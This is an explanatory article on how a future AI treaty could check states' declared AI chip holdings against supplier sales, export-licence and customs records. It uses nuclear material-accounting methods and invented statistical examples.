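# Checking declared AI computing power against chip sales, export licences and customs records

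## What a treaty declaration of computing power could be checked against

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of processors to do the arithmetic behind AI models. The most capable models need huge amounts of it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, the compute used to train such models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Unlike the data and algorithms that developers also need, compute comes from machines. Someone has to make, sell and ship those machines and connect them to a power supply, and a company or public office keeps a record at nearly every step.

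A future AI treaty could require each state to declare the AI chips or computing capacity it holds, and could base the state's duties on that figure. The other parties would then want to compare the declaration with records that the declaring state did not write.

### Why states might misreport

International agreements often impose stricter obligations on some members than on others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person. A country's timetable therefore depended on a figure that came largely from its own reporting.

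An AI treaty could similarly group states into tiers, with the same duties for every state in a tier. States in the lowest tier might only submit a short annual return, while those in the highest might have to open their data centres to inspectors and accept limits on training new models. This would spare countries with a few hundred chips a burden out of proportion to any risk they pose, and inspectors would not have to spend time there. No AI treaty has such tiers yet, and the thresholds used below are invented for illustration.

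Compute is a natural basis for the sorting because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. But it is only a proxy for what a state can do with AI, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A threshold that made sense in one year might be too high a few years later.

If a state's treaty duties depend on how much computing power it declares, it has a reason to under-report. Suppose the top tier begins at 100,000 chips. A state with 110,000 could avoid that tier by leaving out a little over 10,000, fewer than a single large data centre may contain. A state with a million would have to hide nine-tenths of them. States just above a threshold therefore have the strongest temptation to under-report and the best chance of going undetected. Some states might also under-report to protect their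 security. The Board's brief warns of a trade-off between transparency and security, because even basic facts about a data centre, such as its location or capacity, could reveal other things of strategic value.

A government may also over-report to gain standing as an AI power, a governing-body seat that the treaty reserves for large holders, or a larger quota. If the treaty let each state keep 80 percent of the stock it declared in the first year, a state with 100,000 chips that declared 120,000 would be allowed 96,000 instead of 80,000.

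Inspectors can test an inflated figure by asking to see the chips. An understated figure is much harder to catch from inside the country, because inspectors cannot ask to see chips they do not know about. Outside records of production, sale and trade would therefore be most useful for detecting understatement. The EU, the United States and China already have rules under which AI developers report on their own systems, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that such self-reporting does not remove the need for external oversight. That oversight seems at least as necessary when governments report on themselves, since they also control whether inspectors can enter the country.

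### Units for counting unlike chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. Chips differ widely in speed, but a simple count gives a six-year-old chip the same weight as the newest one. Two units of measurement account for these differences.

US export controls measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same product. When formats give different products, the highest one counts. Manufacturers sometimes advertise speeds twice as high by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers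 because they are zeros. TPP excludes this doubling, and a treaty would have to specify whether declarations should exclude it too.

The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing speed. The table below converts a small invented stock with two other Nvidia products, the older A100 and the newer B200, using their rounded speeds on 16-bit numbers.

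| Chip | Number held | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | H100e per chip | H100e in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,000 | 312 | 5,000 | 0.315 | 630 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 989 | 15,800 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B200 | 500 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 1,140 |
| Whole stock | 3,500 | | | | 2,770 |

The 500 newest chips make up a seventh of the stock by number but supply about two-fifths of its computing speed. Misidentifying the model in a shipment can therefore matter more than miscounting the boxes. The H100e unit also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because it computes at the same speed as the H100, even though it has more and faster memory, which helps it run large models. The ratio between two chips can change with the number format, so the parties would have to agree on a format before they could agree on a total.

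### The paper trail of one chip

Nvidia, for example, designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, with an order for wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. Both companies keep a record of the order. TSMC prints the circuits using machines from the Dutch firm ASML and logs each batch of wafers as it moves through the plant. Each wafer has room for about sixty processors of this size, but some fail their electrical tests, so TSMC's log of working processors is a better guide to output than the number of wafers.

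A memory maker separately produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Its delivery notes allow a rough cross-check. An H100 uses five stacks, so a million stacks could go into at most 200,000 H100s. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory on one base and tests the result. This is the first stage at which a finished AI chip exists, and the plant's test records can list each chip individually.

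Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, typically with eight H100s in each, and their build records can link each chip's serial number to the server's. A chip may change owners several times, for example from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, then to a data-centre company. Each seller has an invoice, and some also have a statement from the buyer about where the equipment will go and who will use it.

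If the server crosses a border, the exporter may need a licence, and the licensing office then holds an application that names the goods, the buyer and the stated use. Customs authorities in the exporting and importing countries each receive a separate declaration. At the destination, the data-centre operator enters the server in its inventory, and the supplier may later log repairs, warranty claims or software support for it.

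At the last step, many chips are rented out, and the cloud providers that own them keep customer accounts and usage logs. The customers may be in another country. If a Chinese company rents an H100 in Malaysia, the treaty would have to define whether China or Malaysia "holds" the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists rented capacity abroad among the ways to get around any check that relies on tracing shipments.

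Manufacturing records give the best count of how many chips exist but don't show where the chips will end up. Data-centre records can show exactly where a chip is, but companies inside the declaring state keep most of these records, and its government can pressure those companies. Sales, licence and customs records are needed to link the two.

### A small number of suppliers

Collecting such records worldwide is more feasible for AI chips than for most goods because so few companies make them. TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and Nvidia designs the large majority of AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips are also easy to recognise. A phone processor may be made on a similar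 production line, but it lacks the large high-bandwidth memory and has less circuitry for multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates AI work.

A treaty body could learn about most of the world's new AI chips from perhaps a dozen companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that this concentration reduces the number of players whose consent a verification system needs. It adds that private companies already do comparable work for governments when airlines check passenger lists and banks check customers' identities.

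The suppliers' records have gaps. Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, and there are no sales invoices for the chips it keeps. Smuggled chips appear correctly in the factory's records, but later records omit them or list them under the wrong country. China is the largest gap, since it has its own chip designers and factories, whose records no outsider holds. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200s that Washington allows them because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he judged to be "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Even if he is right, foreign sales records will miss every chip that China makes for itself.

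Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, the firms that hold the records also answer to only a few governments, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A state whose tier under the treaty depended on those records might not regard them as neutral.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No treaty in force requires states to declare their computing power. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. In *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, Wahl describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI and says it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It covers whether uses of AI respect human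 rights, democracy and the rule of law, which has little to do with how many chips a country owns.

Any agreement on compute would need the United States and China, and their leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, he and Donald Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passage does not mention verification, chips or reporting computing power. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel and that the summit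 had produced no major breakthroughs.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing AI and creating a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is a step towards common technical ground, but these methods concern how models behave, and neither side would learn from them how much hardware the other has.

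Accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI in Shenzhen partly differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it records no agreement on military use. Neither account includes a way of checking compliance. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. The text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, which cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and does not mention AI.

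*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions further, including for data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent presented the limits as American policy, with the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and gave no sign that Beijing had accepted them as part of a bargain. The licence files from such sales are among the records that could one day be used to check a Chinese declaration. At present they exist so that Washington can restrict the trade, and the two governments have announced no arrangement for sharing them.

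## Treaty proposals that rely on chip sales records

Researchers have gone further than governments and drafted agreements under which inspectors would read chip suppliers' records. Their papers make technical arguments about what a state could hide and what inspectors could find, but none of the researchers tested a scheme on a real supplier's records. Most of the proposals are also meant to detect secret attempts to train a dangerous AI model. A treaty that sorts states into tiers only requires a count of their chips, so some of the papers' conclusions need adjusting before they apply to it.

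### Accounts that begin at the factory

An early proposal, in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), borrowed its methods from nuclear inspections. Each state would tell an international organisation how many cutting-edge AI chips it has, where they are and what unique identifier each one carries. It would also report its chip-making machines. It could keep AI chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction plants, except for limited time in transit.

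Inspectors would test these accounts by picking identifiers at random from a site's list and asking the operator to show them those chips. An operator who didn't have them might claim to have just shipped them elsewhere, so Baker suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum period. To find chips that aren't on the list, inspectors would count the chips in server rooms and read some of their identifiers.

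This scheme uses purchase records mostly to monitor earlier stages of production. Monitors would watch what chip factories buy, because a factory that orders more material than its declared output requires may be making undeclared chips. They would also watch sales by the factories' suppliers for signs of a secret factory, and orders for data-centre equipment for signs of a hidden data centre.

Baker does not ask for records of chip sales to customers. A system that registers every chip at the factory would need them less, because the register tracks each chip from then on. But the register would have no history of chips sold before it opened. Inspectors could find those only through searches, satellite images, equipment orders and human sources.

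Baker counted at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and tentatively judged the system highly reliable, while labelling it "not a policy suggestion". That judgment rests largely on how well similar methods worked in nuclear arms control. But Baker also reports that a nuclear inspection system designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

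Inspectors could track chips or look for the buildings that hold them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend doing both but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

Scher and Thiergart argue that a violator could avoid building one conspicuous data centre by training a model across several smaller sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each could replace one with 100,000, and a determined government could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide were already above 10 megawatts. They conclude that a state could probably hide such sites if it could get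 the chips.

Most data centres also have little to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, work other than AI accounted for more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity use. A treaty that required states to open every medium-sized data centre would cover many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks, and inspectors would still end up looking for AI chips inside.

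Their remaining argument is that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so watching the plants is easier than searching the world for sites that might be running the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, is the best available test of the claim about hidden sites. It examines how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

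Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are weak evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e limit rests on a single analysis of open sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Still, the 6-megawatt sites that worried Scher and Thiergart fall below the limit, and more efficient chips make the search harder. They cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a workload that needed 10 megawatts in 2024 would need about 4 megawatts on new chips in 2026.

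The case for tracking chips is even stronger if the treaty has tiers. A state's tier depends on its total, so hidden chips count towards it even if they never work together. The state in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips too many for the lower tier, could spread the extra chips over a dozen buildings of about 1 megawatt each, which would probably not be visible to satellites as AI sites.

The supply-chain argument is weaker, because monitoring the factories does not show which country received the chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that lost or stolen chips are hard to find, since from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. Once chips are missing from the records, inspectors have to search for the buildings that house them, which is a good reason to keep both methods.

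Scher and Thiergart also propose a register of chip owners and locations, updated after every sale. They rate it as highly feasible and think governments could set it up in less than a year. But their estimate assumes worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call such assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates.

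### Whose books a draft treaty would open

A year later, MIRI published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By the paper's figures, 100,000 H100s could do that much computing in under three hours, while 16 would need about two years. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

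The coalition would first have to find those chips. Owners would report their clusters to their own government, which would compare the reports with several years of sales records showing who had bought chips. Scher and colleagues want these records from:

- chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq
- server makers, including Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo
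- distributors

Huawei's presence on the list is important, because its records could cover some of China's home-made chips if Beijing let outsiders see them.

Under the plan, domestic authorities would see complete records, while international inspectors could spot-check limited samples. Scher and colleagues think these checks would give some assurance against secret state projects, because even a classified programme has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. This assumption is weakest for a government that can buy from smugglers or from a chip maker it controls. Scher and colleagues also recommend monitoring the black market, partly to catch state projects that evade supply-chain tracking.

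This division of access works well for finding private owners who fail to report, but badly for testing a state's declaration, because the government that made the declaration also holds the complete records. In a tiered treaty, outside inspectors would need either more than spot checks or records obtained directly from suppliers in other countries.

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method of finding chips is for clusters of different sizes. The table gives their ratings for supply-chain tracking and the time they allow for registering clusters of each size. "Somewhat useful" means that authorities could not rely on the method.

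| Cluster size (H100e) | Time allowed for registration | Domestic use | International use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

Scher and colleagues rate the method higher for international inspectors than for domestic authorities at 100 and 16 H100e, which is odd because international inspectors would see fewer records. Scher and colleagues do not explain the difference, but perhaps they were rating the method against the alternatives. Domestic authorities can run sting operations against illegal dealers, pay owners to hand over chips and interview staff, and the paper rates all three as very useful domestically for clusters of 100 H100e. It rates payments and interviews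 lower for international use, and it gives stings no international rating because undercover work across borders would infringe on sovereignty. With fewer other tools, international inspectors would depend more on sales records.

Domestic authorities and international inspectors may also be looking for different things. The authorities have to find every small owner, including people who bought chips second-hand and never appeared on a manufacturer's customer list. The inspectors worry mainly about secret state projects. A state that wanted a large hidden stock would need many small clusters, and buying so many chips would leave more traces.

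Neither explanation fits well with spot checks. A small random sample of sales is unlikely to include the invoice for a particular 16-chip cluster, though it could show that a seller's books are generally unreliable. The ratings are judgements on a coarse scale, not based on measured detection rates, so the high marks for small clusters deserve little weight. Small clusters still matter for a tiered treaty because they add up. For example, 625 clusters of 16 H100s contain 10,000 chips.

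### Supplier documents and physical checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, give supplier information a much smaller role. They describe six main layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

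"Information from data center suppliers" is one of 15 supplementary methods outside these layers. It covers suppliers' public statements and private documents about any specialised equipment a data centre needs. Baker and colleagues classed a method as supplementary if it could not complete any of the main verification tasks, or if a state could clearly get around it even when inspectors used it well.

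They apply this test to the 15 methods as a group, but supplier documents also fail it on their own. An order for cooling equipment may lead inspectors to a hidden data centre, but even a complete file of such orders cannot prove that there are no other hidden data centres. A state could also buy through front companies or forge the paperwork. Baker and colleagues raise the risk of forgery when discussing financial audits, another supplementary method, and add that forgery is harder when employees can report it.

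The main technical layers include a check on chips' chain of custody. Inspectors would verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly with the help of cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The records would contain much of the same information as a sales ledger, which can only indicate where to look unless someone checks it. Under this system, inspectors would go to see whether the chosen chips are where the records place them.

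The RAND ranking also covers more kinds of verification than a tiered treaty would need. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Three concern what known chips are doing, and only one, ruling out hidden clusters, bears on the size of a state's stock. Even some of their tools for that task would not help with a count. For example, a lock that stops chips from running without permission would make a hidden stock useless but would not reveal it. A treaty body that only needed to count chips would therefore have fewer methods to choose from, and would probably have to rely more on supplier records than Baker and colleagues do.

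### New chips and chips already sold

All of these schemes work better for future chips than for existing ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could follow new chips from a small number of plants, but that millions of older chips were already in use. They knew of nobody who had tracked the older chips centrally.

This difference is central to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, including the two from MIRI and the one from RAND. Six include tracking of chip production and seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include efforts to detect illegal chip trading. The proposals therefore cover where chips start and where they should end up more fully than how they might go missing in between.

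For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks each one through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and would halt production at any factory they could not track. Because the system tracks chips individually, it works in principle whether the treaty's threshold is 100,000 chips or 100. A lower threshold makes small thefts in transit more important, and a very low one might eventually make secret chip factories feasible, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider them infeasible today.

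Chips that a state has already hidden are a different problem because inspectors have to find them, and smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most sites to remain detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if they are not deliberately concealed. If states do conceal sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. They conclude that the search becomes intractable as the threshold falls. Sales records can narrow the search, and public research has already linked more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to an owner, but inspectors cannot always tell from a chip's owner which country it is in.

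The optimism about new chips depends on strong assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They also assume that each government enforces the rules properly at home, and do not work out how the United States and China would check each other. Their result applies to a system in which every chip-producing country takes part and someone follows each chip to its destination, which would give a treaty body much more information than sales lists alone.

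In a tiered treaty, the chips a state already holds would form its opening balance, and an error there could last for years. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips when the treaty begins and hides 20,000 of them. If it then buys 300,000 new chips under full tracking, the hidden share of its stock falls from 20 percent to 5 percent. But its declaration still omits the 20,000 chips, which could keep it out of a higher tier if its total is close to a threshold. Scher and colleagues request several years of past sales records, which would help inspectors reconstruct the opening balance, provided that sellers kept serial numbers and later owners can show where the chips went.

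## How the comparison is calculated

The opening balance is the first entry in an account that inspectors could update every year, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. They would add the chips a state acquires, subtract those it gives up, and compare the result with the state's declaration:

Expected stock = verified opening stock + domestic production + imports − re-exports − retirements

Discrepancy = expected stock − declared stock

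All the entries cover the same period and use the same unit, here H100e. Re-exports are chips that entered the country and later left it. Retirements are chips that their owners have destroyed or permanently taken out of use. If the discrepancy is positive, the outside records point to more chips than the state declares. If it is negative, the state may be inflating its figure, or the records may have missed some of its chips.

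The balance counts every chip, including rented ones, toward the country where it is located. If the treaty instead counted rented chips toward the customer's country, inspectors would also need rental records.

The balance also cannot reveal chips that a state hid before the first count. Both the expected and the declared stock omit them, so the discrepancy stays at zero.

### Material unaccounted for

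Nuclear inspectors have long used accounts of this kind, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a register that follows each chip from factory to destruction to nuclear material accountancy. Under the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), plant operators take a physical inventory at the beginning and end of each period and record what enters and leaves in between. The difference between what should be there and what they find is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

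MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. In the chip account, X is production plus imports, Y is re-exports plus retirements, and the state's declaration replaces PE. This substitution weakens the method, because in nuclear accounting PE is a physical count that IAEA inspectors verify on site.

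The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes countable items from bulk material, such as powder or gas. If a site handles only countable items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. If a plant processes bulk material, some MUF is normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA tests statistically whether measurement error could explain the MUF, but only for bulk material.

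Because chips are separate items, an account of them could balance exactly if every chip had a serial number and someone recorded every move. Inspectors who work from sales ledgers and trade statistics would have to estimate some of the entries, so their account would be more like one for powder, where some discrepancy is expected even if nothing is missing.

The statistical test is harder to justify for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA can estimate its measurement errors by calibrating instruments and comparing many past measurements, and it leaves mistakes such as miscopied figures out of the estimate. In a chip account, mistakes and omissions would probably cause most of the error. Inspectors would have to judge their size another way, perhaps by comparing import records with physical counts at a few data centres.

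Accounts with a small percentage error can still be too imprecise for their purpose. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 percent in the material balance of a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. On 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, a 1 percent error is 10 kilograms, which exceeds the IAEA's threshold for concern of 8 kilograms. The IAEA set that threshold at the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

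### An invented example

Suppose a treaty's top tier begins at 100,000 H100e and a state declares 82,000. Inspectors draw up the following account. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Thousand H100e (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Verified opening stock | 30 (1.5) |
| Domestic production | 0 |
| Imports | + 90 (4) |
| Re-exports | − 12 (3) |
| Retirements | − 6 (1) |
| **Expected stock** | **102 (5.3)** |
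| Declared stock | 82 |
| **Discrepancy** | **20 (5.3)** |

A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true figure. If the errors follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve, the true figure lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95 percent of the time.

Independent errors partly cancel, so inspectors add their squares and take the square root: √(1.5² + 4² + 3² + 1²) = √28.25, or about 5.3. The declaration adds no error because it is the figure the inspectors are testing. Imports contribute 16 of the 28.25 and re-exports 9, although the state re-exported only 12,000 H100e. Better trade records would therefore improve the result far more than better records of scrapped chips.

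The discrepancy of 20,000 is 3.8 times its standard error. If the declaration were true and the error estimates were accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 12,000 cases. Either the declaration is wrong or the records contain a mistake the inspectors have not allowed for.

If the records are sound, the state's declaration is almost certainly too low, but its tier is much less certain. The expected stock is 2,000 above the threshold of 100,000, or 0.4 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the stock, there is about a 65 percent chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold, and roughly a one in three chance that the state belongs in the lower tier.

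The two results differ because the expected stock of 102,000 is far from the declared 82,000 but close to the threshold of 100,000. To be 95 percent sure that the state belonged in the top tier, inspectors would have to reduce the combined error from 5,300 to about 1,200, which is less than the error in the opening stock alone. A treaty could make a badly wrong declaration a breach in itself, but someone would still have to decide the state's tier.

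### False alarms and detection power

Inspectors should decide in advance how large a discrepancy will trigger an investigation. Suppose they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each honest state and use a one-sided test, which looks only for under-reporting. With a standard error of 5,300 H100e, the threshold is then about 8,700 H100e.

The detection power is the chance that the alarm goes off when a state is hiding chips. A state that hides 10,000 H100e will show a discrepancy of 10,000 on average, but errors in the records push the figure up or down. It exceeds the trigger of 8,700 in about 59 percent of cases. The IAEA generally keeps the risk of a false alarm lower and gives 1 percent as an example. A 1 percent risk would raise the trigger here to about 12,400.

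| Hidden stock (H100e) | Chance of detection, 5% false-alarm risk | Chance of detection, 1% false-alarm risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 33% |
| 15,000 | 88% | 69% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 92% |

Even a 5 percent risk of a false alarm leads to many false alarms if most states are honest. Suppose 100 states had accounts like this one, and five of them each hid 10,000 H100e. Inspectors would detect about three of the five, but about five of the 95 honest states would also set off the alarm, so most of the states under investigation would have done nothing wrong. The IAEA therefore classes a significant difference as a "possible anomaly" that still needs an explanation, not as proof of diversion.

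A government that knows the size of the error can hide computing power within it. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for removing an amount of material small enough to pass as measurement error. In the example, a state could hide 5,000 H100e with about a three-in-four chance of escaping the 5 percent alarm. Doing so every year would be riskier, because the IAEA's method also includes adding up MUF over several periods and looking for trends.

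### Unrecorded re-exports and false retirements

Now suppose that another 10,000 H100e of the state's imports went on to a third country and that nobody recorded the shipment. Inspectors who don't know about it will still calculate a discrepancy of 20,000. Once they find out, they have to raise re-exports from 12,000 to 22,000, and the results change considerably:

| | Before correction | After correction |
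|---|---|---|
| Expected stock (H100e) | 102,000 | 92,000 |
| Discrepancy (H100e) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Discrepancy in standard errors | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Chance that the true stock exceeds 100,000 | 65% | 7% |

The remaining discrepancy would still trigger the 5 percent alarm but not the 1 percent alarm. The state now almost certainly belongs in the lower tier. The reliability of the statistics depended on how much error the inspectors allowed for in re-exports. They had allowed for a standard error of 3,000, and the missing shipment was more than three times as large.

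A state accused of hiding chips would have good reason to claim it had shipped them to a third country, whether or not it had. Inspectors would want to see that country's import record or, better, the chips themselves.

Retirements are even easier to invent because they need no foreign partner. If the state in the example reported 26,000 retirements instead of 6,000, the expected stock would fall to 82,000 and the discrepancy would disappear. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for nuclear entries that an operator could misuse in this way, such as discarded material that nobody has verified. To prevent false retirements of chips, Baker suggests that inspectors watch the chips being destroyed. Alternatively, states could be required to store old chips until they are obsolete.

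### Errors that do not average out

The square-root rule works only for independent errors. Suppose the 90,000 H100e of imports arrive in 90 equal shipments and the figure for each is typically wrong by 10 percent. If some figures are too high and others too low at random, the error in the total is about 950 H100e. If every figure is 10 percent too high, the total is 9,000 H100e too high. More records of the same kind would not reduce this second type of error, which the IAEA calls systematic.

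Unit conversion is one likely source of error. A server with eight B200 chips counts as about 18 H100 equivalents (H100e). If an importer records 1,000 of these servers as eight-chip H100 servers, the account will show 8,000 H100e instead of 18,000. Inspectors would miss 10,000 H100e even though the number of servers was right.

Counting the same sale twice could make an honest state appear to be hiding chips. If a chip designer sells 5,000 H100s to a server maker, which resells them inside its servers, inspectors who add up both companies' sales will count 10,000, and the state could appear to be hiding 5,000. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the overlap. Inspectors could also count the same chips twice during physical inspections if an operator moved them from one data centre to another between visits. The IAEA faces this problem with "borrowed" nuclear material, and its inspectors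 can respond by visiting several plants at the same time.

When trade is growing, shipping delays make an exporter's annual figures higher than the importer's. Suppose chips take a month to arrive, and monthly shipments rise from 5,000 H100e in one December to 10,000 in the next. The exporter's figures for the second year include the 10,000 still in transit at the end of the year but omit the 5,000 that were shipped the previous December and arrived in January, so they overstate the year's arrivals by 5,000. The IAEA deals with such lags by matching each shipment of nuclear material with its receipt. Twice a year, it sends states a statement of the results with any requests for further information.

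Uncertainty about how long chips last can produce a larger error, because the error grows each year. If a state starts with 100,000 identical chips and adds none, inspectors who assume that owners retire 5 percent of the remaining chips each year will expect about 81,500 after four years. If the true rate is 10 percent, only about 65,600 will be left, and the inspectors will suspect the state of hiding about 16,000 chips that no longer exist. The treaty would also have to define retirement, since an unplugged chip in a warehouse may still work.

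Inspectors could allow for such problems by adding another error term. Adding a term of 5,000 H100e to the example would raise the combined error from 5,300 to 7,300 and reduce the chance of detecting 10,000 hidden H100e from 59 to 39 percent. Regular physical counts would help more. In nuclear accounting, the count that ends one period also begins the next, so earlier errors don't carry over. Without a new count, yearly errors of 5,000 would grow to about 11,000 after five years if they were independent, or 25,000 if they were all in the same direction.

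Dividing the account into smaller ones also helps. The IAEA calculates MUF separately for each "material balance area", which may be a plant or part of one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes a similar approach to stolen electricity in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the power that meters recorded further down. With measurements from about 9,000 devices, it could estimate where the missing power was going, and it eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent.

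A treaty body could keep separate balances for each chip model and each large importer. A wrong conversion factor for the B200 would then affect only the B200 balances, making the error easier to find. But chip inspectors would have to rely on companies and governments to report each transfer, whereas BC Hydro had working meters at several levels of its network.

A single worldwide balance gives much less information. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace the owners of all but about a million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips. They use the untraced remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is ten times the tier threshold in the example, and it does not show which country has the chips.

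### Spot checks

Inspectors could not check every entry in a large company's sales records, but they could check a random sample. If a share *f* of the entries is false and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of missing them, and the chance that all *n* checks miss them is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 5 percent of the entries are false, 60 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The length of the record makes little difference. For a list of 82,000 chips with 4,100 false entries, the IAEA's formula for sample sizes also gives 60.

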